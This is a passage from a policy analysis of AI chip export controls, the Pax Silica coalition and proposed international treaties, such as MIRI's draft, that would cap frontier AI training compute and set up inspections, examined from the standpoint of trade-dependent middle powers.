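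*Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, also counts the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as founding members, though ITIF does not list either among the original signatories. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips in question, had only guest status, as did the EU at first. Elcano thought this suited Washington, which preferred to deal with European countries one at a time. Brookings reports that the EU signed in late June 2026, after France had initially opposed it.

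In the same week, 35 countries signed a separate text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Neither it nor the *Pax Silica Declaration* is binding. The table lists the main commitments in each and their likely effect on AI development.

| Subject | What signatories support | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Partnerships on "frontier foundation models" and other AI technology | Faster development |
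| Compute | Investment in new data centres and wider access to computing power | Faster development |
| Regulation | A "pro-growth regulatory environment" | Fewer obstacles for developers |
| Access | An effort to give trusted partners the full range of AI technology | Faster development in member countries |
| Sensitive technology | Help in enforcing one another's policies against "undue access" | Slower development in countries outside the group |
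| Trade | Joint responses to dumping and overcapacity | Little direct effect on models |

Neither text limits how large or capable a model can be. The signatories want AI to be "secure" and "trusted", which could include safety testing, but they don't commit to doing anything about a model that fails a test. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the June statement as favouring growth over strict regulation. A member could set a tight cap on training without breaking any promise, but this would go against the spirit of what it had signed.

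The texts don't mention China either, but their references to dumping and trusted suppliers make the target clear enough. When the State Department announced nine new members in June, it presented the initiative as a way to reduce global dependence on China, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

In return, members get a share in joint investment projects and, in theory, better treatment in a crisis. Elcano distinguishes "allies", who help build American technology, from "clients", who can only buy it, and expects the United States to serve its allies first if supplies run short. But the American access restrictions of June 2026 covered Japanese and South Korean users, even though both countries were founding members. The Japanese government could reasonably conclude that membership is useful but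 guarantees little.

### A letter about loyalty

In July 2026 China launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves and had joined Pax Silica only weeks before, joined the Chinese organisation as well.

The State Department responded by drafting a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the June statement. Reuters obtained the draft, and The Jerusalem Post published its report as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. American officials wrote that signing Pax Silica was a commitment, and that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters couldn't find out when, or whether, the department would send it.

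Brookings points out that the phrase "duplicative initiatives" could apply to groups that have nothing to do with China. A European, Canadian and Australian project to build a frontier model might count, since it would duplicate what American companies offer. Brookings also lists ways Washington could pressure such a project, including licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, tariffs on semiconductors, and its security relationships with the members.

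If American officials did this, they would be asking allies not to build frontier models of their own. They would have commercial and strategic reasons, much as Kissinger's staff worried about losing influence. This form of restraint would do little to limit frontier AI, because the allies would keep paying American companies, which would spend the money on better models.

Washington has shown little sign so far of objecting to models built by its allies. Nvidia has promised South Korea far more chips than the country's frontier project needs. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, who expects growing calls for AI sovereignty to lead much of the world towards Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. If the American government fears this, it would probably rather allow chip sales to a South Korean developer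 than see the country turn to Chinese models.

### The United Arab Emirates changes suppliers

The UAE has made two technology bargains with the United States, one nuclear and one about AI. In 2009 it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, and the United States agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power. A South Korean consortium then built four reactors there. The nuclear bargain clearly rewarded the UAE for giving up a dangerous capability.

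The AI bargain concerned the UAE's choice of partners. G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, had close ties to Chinese firms, including the equipment maker Huawei. American officials feared that advanced technology would leak to China through G42. Under U.S. pressure, G42 began removing Chinese equipment in 2023, and its investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

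The larger reward came in May 2025, when the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Press reports described a plan for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. Approvals came more slowly than the announcement suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is still three and a half times the number South Korea plans to buy for its frontier project, though South Korea's chips will be a newer generation.

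The UAE gave up cheaper Chinese equipment and the freedom to play suppliers off against each other. It also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, who runs the Pax Silica initiative, stressed at its June 2026 summit how closely the two countries were working together.

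This bargain almost certainly sped up AI development, but by less than one might expect from the number of chips. Many of the chips bound for Abu Dhabi would otherwise have gone to another data centre, because Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes. The UAE mainly contributes the electricity, land and money that American developers need to use more chips. The deal may also have slowed Chinese developers slightly, because American licences come with checks on where the chips end up. According to Elcano, smugglers had brought advanced chips into China through the UAE, among other routes.

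The United States does not seem to have offered the UAE chips in return for a limit on the models that it trained with them, although it might have done so if it had followed its own nuclear precedent. The UAE would have had good reason to consider such an offer, because most of what it wants from AI doesn't depend on training the world's largest model.

### The Netherlands gives up a customer

ASML has never sold an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. In 2019, after American lobbying, the Dutch government let a licence for the first sale lapse. In September 2023 it also began requiring licences for the better models of an older type of machine, which prints circuits with deep ultraviolet light. A few months later it revoked some licences.

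ASML expected this second round of restrictions to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its Chinese sales, which were about €7.3 billion in 2023. It therefore stood to lose roughly €0.7–1.1 billion a year, or 3 to 4 per cent of its total revenue. The loss from never selling its most advanced machines to China is probably larger, but nobody can measure it because Chinese chip makers were never free to order them.

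ASML's sales to China nevertheless rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36 per cent of its revenue that year. Chinese companies were buying as many of the permitted machines as they could, partly because they feared that the next restrictions would cover those too. Meanwhile, demand for the forbidden machines was strong in Taiwan and South Korea, so ASML was better placed than most exporters to lose a customer.

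The Netherlands got little reward for its controls on chip-making equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended its own controls to equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, but it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which already had similar controls. The exemption let the Dutch government keep deciding on ASML's licences itself. The Netherlands avoided a penalty, since Washington could otherwise have tried to block the sales directly. ASML makes the light source for its best machines in California, so it couldn't easily have ignored an American ban.

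This case supports the weaker version of Solingen's claim. A trading state stopped its most valuable technology company from selling to a large market because an irreplaceable ally insisted. The case is also the best evidence so far that governments will withhold inputs for AI. Elcano reports that South Korean memory makers limited both their sales to China and the upgrading of their Chinese factories after similar direct pressure from Washington.

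The restriction slowed AI development in China, whose chip makers have had to use older machines in more complicated and wasteful ways, but it didn't slow development at the frontier. The machines that China couldn't buy went to factories that make chips for American developers, so the leading companies may even have gained a little. A Dutch restriction that applied to every customer would be different, and we can learn almost nothing from the experience with China about whether ASML would tolerate one.

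### China, the customer under penalty

China has suffered the heaviest penalties over AI of any trading state. In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, along with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that complied with the rules, and a year later Washington banned most of those too. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened further for the Chinese market.

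That restriction lasted about three months. China had begun limiting exports of rare-earth magnets, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need, and the H20 became part of the negotiations. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, publicly linked the chip sales to a deal over magnets. In December 2025 the United States approved sales of a much better chip, the H200, to selected Chinese customers.

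Elcano gives two explanations for the H200 decision. The United States may be content to keep China six to eighteen months behind, selling it older chips and using the revenue to develop new ones. The decision was also a concession to Nvidia, which wants foreign buyers because its largest American customers are designing their own chips.

China regained access by threatening American industries and by being a profitable market, and neither had anything to do with how it develops AI. It did not have to slow its developers, submit to inspections or promise anything about the safety of their models. Other governments watching this could easily decide that a chokepoint of their own is worth more than restraint.

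Chinese companies could also get round the controls by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. In mid-November 2026 the United States moved to stop this with a rule requiring licences for chips in data centres that sell substantial computing power to Chinese customers. Cloud companies have 90 days to apply. seldon.report's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to south-east Asia* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes the first effects. Nvidia told manufacturers such as Dell to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Banks withheld about $500 million in credit from a Singaporean company that had planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Washington also blacklisted seven firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to seldon.report's *Huawei convicted of fraud and stealing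 trade secrets in US trial* (2026).

Singapore was one of the seven original members of Pax Silica, but membership did not protect it from the halt. The halt may turn out to be short. Still, the lenders seem to have anticipated penalties, much as the importers in Solingen's account did. If Washington ever wanted to discourage something other than business with China, lenders would probably pass that pressure on to borrowers just as fast.

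### What the penalties did to Chinese developers

The chip controls have clearly hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power. The report relied on unnamed sources, so the estimate deserves some caution, but a slowdown is plausible.

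Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite the controls. Some became better at training models with fewer or weaker chips. Washington also accuses Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American ones, and in April 2026 it told its diplomats to warn other governments about this, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). We can't observe how far Chinese AI would have got with unlimited chips. It might well have matched American AI, in which case the controls slowed it considerably.

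The export controls also strengthened the case for self-reliance in China. In 2024 the Chinese government created a new chip investment fund worth 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Huawei expanded its production of AI chips. When Nvidia was allowed to sell the H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, although several wanted to.

Like Solingen's computer importers, those companies had lost access to foreign technology because of a conflict over national security. But they had no specific policy change to ask of their own government, because the United States had never said what China would have to do to get the chips back. The people who had long argued that foreign suppliers were unreliable seemed to have been right.

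China's Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, already aimed to replace foreign chips seven years before the first major restrictions. American pressure probably sped up the effort, increased its funding, and made private companies more willing to buy Chinese chips.

### Does China refute the theory?

China trades more goods than any other country, but it responded to economic penalties by racing harder. This seems to contradict Solingen's theory of how trading states behave.

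One reply is that the theory excludes great powers. This defence is legitimate, but it is stronger if "great power" is defined in advance, because otherwise any country that contradicts the theory could be reclassified as one afterwards. For AI, a state might count as a great power if it could rebuild the supply chain on its own within about ten years of losing its foreign suppliers. China might be able to do that, but South Korea and the Netherlands could not, and the EU probably couldn't either.

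More importantly, the United States never offered China a choice between racing and trading. China could not have regained its chip supply by cancelling a training run. This episode is therefore poor evidence of how China, or any other country, would respond to a conditional offer. We would learn much more if China refused an offer of chips in return for a verified limit on training that the United States also observed.

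The Chinese case is still a warning about smaller states. Solingen wrote that harsh terms from abroad can undermine the coalitions that favour cooperation, because their opponents can blame them for the hardship. She was writing about the conditions that international lenders attach to loans, but a chip embargo could have the same effect. A South Korean government that had relied on foreign suppliers and then lost them would have trouble defending that reliance at the next election.

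### Could the same leverage reward restraint?

The United States already has much of what it would need to monitor a limit on AI training. An export licence for AI chips can specify who may use them, where, and whether the buyer may resell them. Under the November rule, cloud companies will have to identify their large customers. A limit on training would require similar information, plus a way to check how much computing power each customer used in a single run.

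Washington has also tried to limit how many chips other countries can get. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a "diffusion framework" that set no limit for 18 close allies and allowed most other countries about 50,000 advanced chips each over several years. Ten EU members were in the first group, and the other seventeen faced the limit. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes the framework's purpose as creating alliances by controlling access. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before it took effect.

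The framework would have kept many countries far from the frontier. But it would have given trusted allies more chips regardless of how they used them, so it didn't reward restraint. To encourage restraint, the United States would have to give more chips, or a stronger guarantee of access, to countries that accepted a limit on training.

Accepting such a limit could be a real sacrifice. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips in South Korea's frontier project performs 2 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Together they would reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in South Korea's AI law, in about 58 days. A licence that capped training runs at that level would rule out the longer runs that the project is presumably for. Companies could still use the chips to run finished models all year.

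Nvidia might not object strongly to a limit on foreign buyers, because few of them want to train models of that size. It would have far more to lose from a limit on its largest customers, which are American technology companies. But a limit that exempted those companies would not slow frontier AI development.

Foreign governments would notice the exemption too. Solingen warned that international rules lose legitimacy if weaker countries see them as a way for powerful ones to stay in control, and thought that rules binding everyone would help. The NPT's promise of disarmament did this, at least on paper. American export law has no equivalent, because it governs what foreigners may buy, not what a company in California may train. Congress would have to pass a separate law to restrict training.

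So a president and a majority in Congress would have to want it. Some people in the industry already do. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They have expertise and public attention, but the officials who control export licences have spent 2026 promoting a statement in favour of faster growth.

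China would matter almost as much as France did in 1974, because a country that disliked American terms could turn to Chinese chips and open-weight models, which are good enough for many uses. Beijing also worries about losing control of powerful models, and Reuters reported in August that it was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of the best ones. The United States and China are still far from a shared policy, but American and Soviet officials began cooperating with little more than a common dislike of new nuclear powers.

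The middle powers could also try to set terms themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers saw Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce chokepoints. In principle, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could use their chokepoints to demand limits on the largest developers. So far they have used them only against China, at Washington's request. If they used them against American companies, they would be threatening both their best customers and their main protector.

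They have a more modest option, which Solingen called "reverse conditionality". A government that favours open trade can warn its foreign partners that they will have to deal with its country's nationalists instead unless they offer better terms. After the June cut-off, South Korean negotiators could truthfully say that without guaranteed access to American models, voters will expect the country to build its own. They could offer to keep their frontier project below an agreed limit in return for a guarantee. American officials might accept even if they cared nothing about slowing AI, because the deal would give their companies a secure market and one less competitor.

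## Would integrated states join a treaty that limits frontier AI?

If South Korea kept its frontier project small in return for access to American models, American companies could go on racing, whereas a treaty could limit them too. No government is negotiating such a treaty yet, but researchers have worked out two designs in enough detail to show what a country like South Korea or the Netherlands would have to accept.

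In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a draft agreement that the United States and China would lead. The other proposal is an agreement among middle powers, which would start without either superpower and try to bring both in. Both proposals aim to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task, which their designers think could cause human extinction.

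### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so their draft limits the number of computing operations used in a training run.

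| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approval and monitoring |
| New model | Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Over 10²³ | Banned |

The ceiling is very low, at a tenth of the level where the European Union's extra duties for developers begin and a hundredth of the level in South Korea's AI law. At the chip speed assumed earlier, South Korea's planned frontier project would reach it in about 14 hours. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the best models of 2025 to leave a margin for error, and they call their numbers guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

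Companies could keep running their existing models, including those far above the ceiling. They could also develop specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, sometimes with an exemption from the limits. But the draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose models, because such research would let developers do more with the same computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates suggesting that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Without the research restrictions, the ceiling would soon stop limiting capabilities. The draft restricts research into faster AI chips for similar reasons.

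Members would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. This would apply to any group with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They would also track new chips, including the memory chips that South Korea makes, from the factory onwards.

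Under MIRI's draft agreement, countries that stay out would find it very hard to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. MIRI also suggests that members ban imports of outsiders' AI services and offer countries that join access to shared computing clusters. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. As a last resort, the draft lets members sabotage or attack facilities where they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence.

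A member that left the treaty would lose almost as much as a state that never joined. It must give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. South Korea, for example, couldn't leave and keep its best chip factories, whereas North Korea kept its reactor when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Who would control it?

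The United States and China would be the initial members of the executive council that runs the agreement. They would decide by consensus, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that manages inspections. They could also amend the treaty between themselves, because the treaty's other members may only recommend changes.

This gives the other members little protection if a superpower cheats. A short-notice inspection needs the council's consensus, so if Japan suspected a secret Chinese project, China could block the inspection. Japan would then have to rely on American intelligence to detect the project.

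Companies would also have to let a competitor's government inspect their work. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. A Japanese robot maker training a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data to the technical body's staff, although it competes with Chinese robot makers. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they could still learn a good deal from what they saw.

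Taiwan would find the arrangement hardest to accept. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could follow the rules without formally joining, much as it already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States. But sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus, so China could have a veto over the machines that TSMC buys. A Taiwanese government seems very unlikely to agree to that while China threatens to invade.

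Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, and they mention states with "specific leverage over AI development" as possible members. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all have such leverage. They would be wise to insist on seats before signing, since the two superpowers could refuse them afterwards.

### A coalition without the superpowers

The proposed middle-power agreement is meant for countries that can neither win the AI race nor stop it. Such a country may end up allying itself with a superpower and hoping that the winner respects its sovereignty. Its designers call this a "vassal's wager" and think middle powers would do better to act together.

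Members would accept training limits and inspections like those in the MIRI draft. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to nonmembers and restrict imports of their AI services. If a nonmember's AI research crossed an agreed red line, all members would respond at once. They would start with tighter export controls, then escalate to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

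The treaty would tie each penalty to a red line in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect and no single member would have to take the blame for imposing it. The designers hope that staying out will hurt a state more as the group grows. Eventually either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, and the other would have to join too.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, governments could sign without cutting off any customers. The table shows approximate shares, based on IMF figures for GDP at market exchange rates and UN population estimates for 2025.

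| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Both thresholds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 24% | 8% | No |
| The same, plus Britain, Canada, Australia | 31% | 10% | No |
| The same, plus Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan | 35% | 22% | Yes |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Canada, Australia, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico | 21% | 30% | Yes |

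The rich democracies have more than enough income to qualify but only about half the population. India alone could more than fill the gap. Without India, they would need roughly four other very populous countries. A group without the EU could also qualify, but it would need nearly every other large economy friendly to the United States.

India's importance may be a reason to prefer this design to MIRI's. India objects to the NPT's special treatment of five countries, and it would probably object to a council of two. It might prefer an agreement that applied the same limits to everyone, although it also wants its own AI industry.

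The thresholds are a poor measure of leverage, though. The EU and India could together meet both, which would bring in ASML's machines but not TSMC or the Korean memory makers. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together control most of the chokepoints outside the United States, yet they would have less than half the required population. The designers could instead have named the countries that must join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 does this, and it still isn't in force because some of its 44 named countries have not ratified it.

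### What would businesses gain and lose?

The two designs would affect the same companies very differently.

| | MIRI draft | Middle-power agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip exporter | Keeps customers in member countries, but may face a limit on production and has to stop much of its research | Loses American and Chinese customers until those countries join |
| Manufacturer that imports AI | Keeps existing models and gets few better ones, like its competitors in other member countries | May lose American models while competitors outside the group keep them |
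| Aspiring model builder | Can't train anything close to the leaders' existing models | Gets some protection from foreign competition, but faces a low ceiling and may lose its supply of American chips |

Exporters might tolerate a limit on training alone, but under the MIRI draft the council could also limit chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Suppose half of the AI chips now in use were sold in the past year and chips last five years. Replacing a fifth of the chips in use each year would take 40 per cent of current sales. If 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports go to AI data centres, the fall in sales would cost it about $23 billion a month at November's level, or 19 per cent of its total exports.

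The middle-power agreement would probably cost South Korea even more at first. On the same assumption, about $38 billion a month of its exports go to AI data centres, most of which are in the United States or China. South Korea would have to stop supplying them before it knew whether either country would join.

The research restrictions in the MIRI draft have one attraction for exporters, in that they would protect the lead of ASML and TSMC. Chinese companies need research to catch up, so China would presumably try to negotiate the restrictions away.

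A shipbuilder that uses AI but doesn't develop it has much less to fear from the MIRI draft, as long as existing models stay available. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models could stay available because they didn't seem clearly able to help much in building superintelligence. But AI systems now do much of the coding in leading labs. Barnett warns that if a model can greatly speed up AI research, governments would have to monitor how people run it, possibly even on small clusters. Negotiators might therefore have to restrict some models the shipbuilder already uses, and probably more of them the longer they wait.

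Model builders would have the strongest complaint. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. American companies could keep selling such models, while a South Korean newcomer would have to stay below 10²⁴. The NPT was unequal too, but it at least promised non-nuclear members civilian nuclear technology. The MIRI draft doesn't oblige the United States to let other members use American models. After the June 2026 cut-off, South Korea and Japan would probably ask for that obligation before any other change.

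### Could members withstand retaliation?

The United States and China would both want other countries to join the MIRI agreement, so they would put pressure on countries that refused. South Korean chip makers depend on Dutch and American equipment, so South Korea could not stay outside for long without damaging its largest industry. Similar pressure led South Korea and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs. If the United States and China agreed on limits, most integrated states would probably accept them, even on fairly poor terms. Scher and colleagues expect the same, but they acknowledge that neither superpower currently has the political will.

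Members of the middle-power coalition would be in a much weaker position. The United States and China together have about 43 per cent of world GDP, so a coalition that had just reached 20 per cent would be threatening to isolate two economies with a combined GDP twice its own. In November 2026, 47 per cent of South Korea's exports went to those two countries. Exports equal about half of South Korea's GDP, so a complete break would endanger sales worth nearly a quarter of GDP. The loss of income would be smaller, because many exports contain imported parts, but still very large.

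The United States could approach members separately instead of confronting the whole group. It could offer South Korea or Japan a private deal, or remind them that they depend on it for defense. The proposal's designers acknowledge that their first version doesn't deal with this problem, and suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect. These might keep members in, but would also make governments more reluctant to join. The designers think the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced that superintelligence threatened their countries' survival.

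The coalition would have some leverage, since American companies couldn't replace TSMC or ASML for years. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* points out that a country may be able to use its supply-chain leverage only once before its customers look elsewhere. A single use might be enough if it produced a lasting treaty. However, an embargo would not remove the chips already in American and Chinese data centres. If the superpowers' leaders believed superintelligence was only two or three years away, they might accept almost any economic loss to reach it.

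Each government therefore has good reason to wait for others to sign first. The thresholds remove the disadvantage of signing early only if the United States doesn't punish countries for signing, and its draft letter to Pax Silica members suggests it might.

### Should they bargain with Washington instead?

Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China and to demand continued access to frontier AI in return. It says they should ask for the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. It advises them against building their own frontier models, because catching up looks too hard.

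This strategy needs a threat behind it. Forethought thinks that if the United States refuses, middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead. It also suggests that allies might eventually secure the means to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promises. The allies would also demand that any superintelligence be designed to refuse to help conquer or coerce them.

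One advantage of the plan over a treaty is that a government could start immediately, without waiting for China or for a fifth of the world. The plan is also close to what most integrated states already do, and to Leicht's advice that they secure several sources of imported AI alongside modest models of their own. The middle-power agreement would cut off some of those imports. Brookings likewise warns middle powers against severing valuable partnerships.

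Integrated states would struggle to make a credible threat to switch sides. Taiwan can hardly threaten to arm China, which it fears will invade, and Japan and South Korea would risk their American defence guarantees. The Netherlands could make the threat more credibly, but the United States has already shown that it can restrict ASML's sales. It is even harder to imagine any of these states destroying an ally's data centres.

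Forethought thinks middle powers should demand a pause or slowdown if the United States seems to be heading for total dominance, but expects that it may refuse. It also warns that their leverage will shrink as the United States pulls further ahead. A government that uses its leverage to get access now may have little left to demand a limit later, unless it can get both in the same negotiation.

### Would China keep its side of the bargain?

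Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that any treaty would mainly restrain the democracies. Their article, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, appeared at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They write that courts and regulators would make American companies comply, while the Chinese government would make sure its own companies didn't. They also argue that China has more to gain from a pause because it is behind. They compare the likely result to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements.

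Dodge and Hochberg also think inspectors would have nothing useful to count. The same model can draft a legal document and a fraudulent email, and it has no physical part, like a missile or warhead, that reveals its purpose. Even today's simpler chip controls have gaps. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg would prefer that the United States deny China as much technology as it can, pressuring allies where necessary.

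Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could count chips and the operations in each training run. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 H100s, but aren't sure about clusters of 1,000. On their assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A cluster of 10,000 could reach 10²⁶ in four months.

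Dodge and Hochberg are probably right that a determined government could break the rules on a small scale, but a secret attempt to overtake the leading developers would be much harder to hide. Their own policy of denying China chips has a similar weakness, since it also depends on tracking chips, but without any right to inspect Chinese data centres. The more serious risk is that hidden research makes small clusters far more useful.

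Chinese cheating matters to an integrated state for different reasons than it does to the United States. The Netherlands, which has no frontier lead, would lose export sales and, if the agreement collapsed, might find that its customers had turned to other suppliers. South Korea and Taiwan would also worry about what a neighbour's army could do with a secretly trained model.

### Do the countries left behind gain most?

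A country that can't win the race for frontier AI still shares its dangers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three: a rival may get there first, the competition may lead to war, and people may lose control of the AI. The paper is about the United States and China, but the case for limits seems even stronger for South Korea. It would suffer from a war or a loss of control like everyone else, and the first danger, another country winning, is the expected outcome for it.

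A state would avoid much more expected loss through a treaty that binds the leaders than by holding back alone. In the invented example used earlier, holding back alone would spare South Korea an expected loss of only 0.08 per cent of income a year. A treaty that removed the whole risk would spare it 0.8 per cent, while its model builders would give up roughly the same amount.

This argument is sound but leaves out how much some of these countries earn from the race. Under the assumptions above, a limit on chip production would cost South Korea far more than 0.8 per cent of its income. The result would change if the risk were much higher than in the example, and people who expect human extinction would find the comparison absurd. An EU member with no chip industry would lose less and should find a treaty easier to support.

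A treaty's appeal to countries in second or third place also depends on where it sets the limit. A cap at the leaders' present level would let Mistral or SK Telecom close the gap. The MIRI ceiling would make these countries safer, but it would leave their companies behind for as long as it lasted, because it is far below the models that American companies could keep.

### What governments have signed

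On 9 November 2026 the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms. The signatories also support outside testing "where appropriate" and sharing warnings about serious incidents.

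The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, so a government could sign it and still expand its frontier AI programme. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it as weak. The call's text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes AI as an unprecedented source of progress and gives "safe adoption" as the goal.

The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and most EU members, including Germany, were not among the original signatories, although the Japanese company Sakana AI was. The list remains open to new signatories. The Netherlands is the only signatory that controls a major chokepoint in the chip supply chain. If the six countries had signed the middle-power agreement, they would have brought it about 7 per cent of world GDP and 2 per cent of world population.

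In another appeal in September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign it. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to take international AI standards to the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has repeatedly called for global governance of AI. Such governance could include a limit on training, but it could also consist only of testing standards and incident reports, which would be much easier to agree on.

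No economically integrated state appears to have publicly backed a binding limit on frontier training. Governments' priorities may be one reason. According to Stanford FSI, debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic dangers that all countries share, and many middle powers care more about dependence on foreign companies. A government worried about dependence will want reliable access to foreign models or a model of its own. Neither treaty design guarantees that access, and both would restrict a government's ability to develop its own model.
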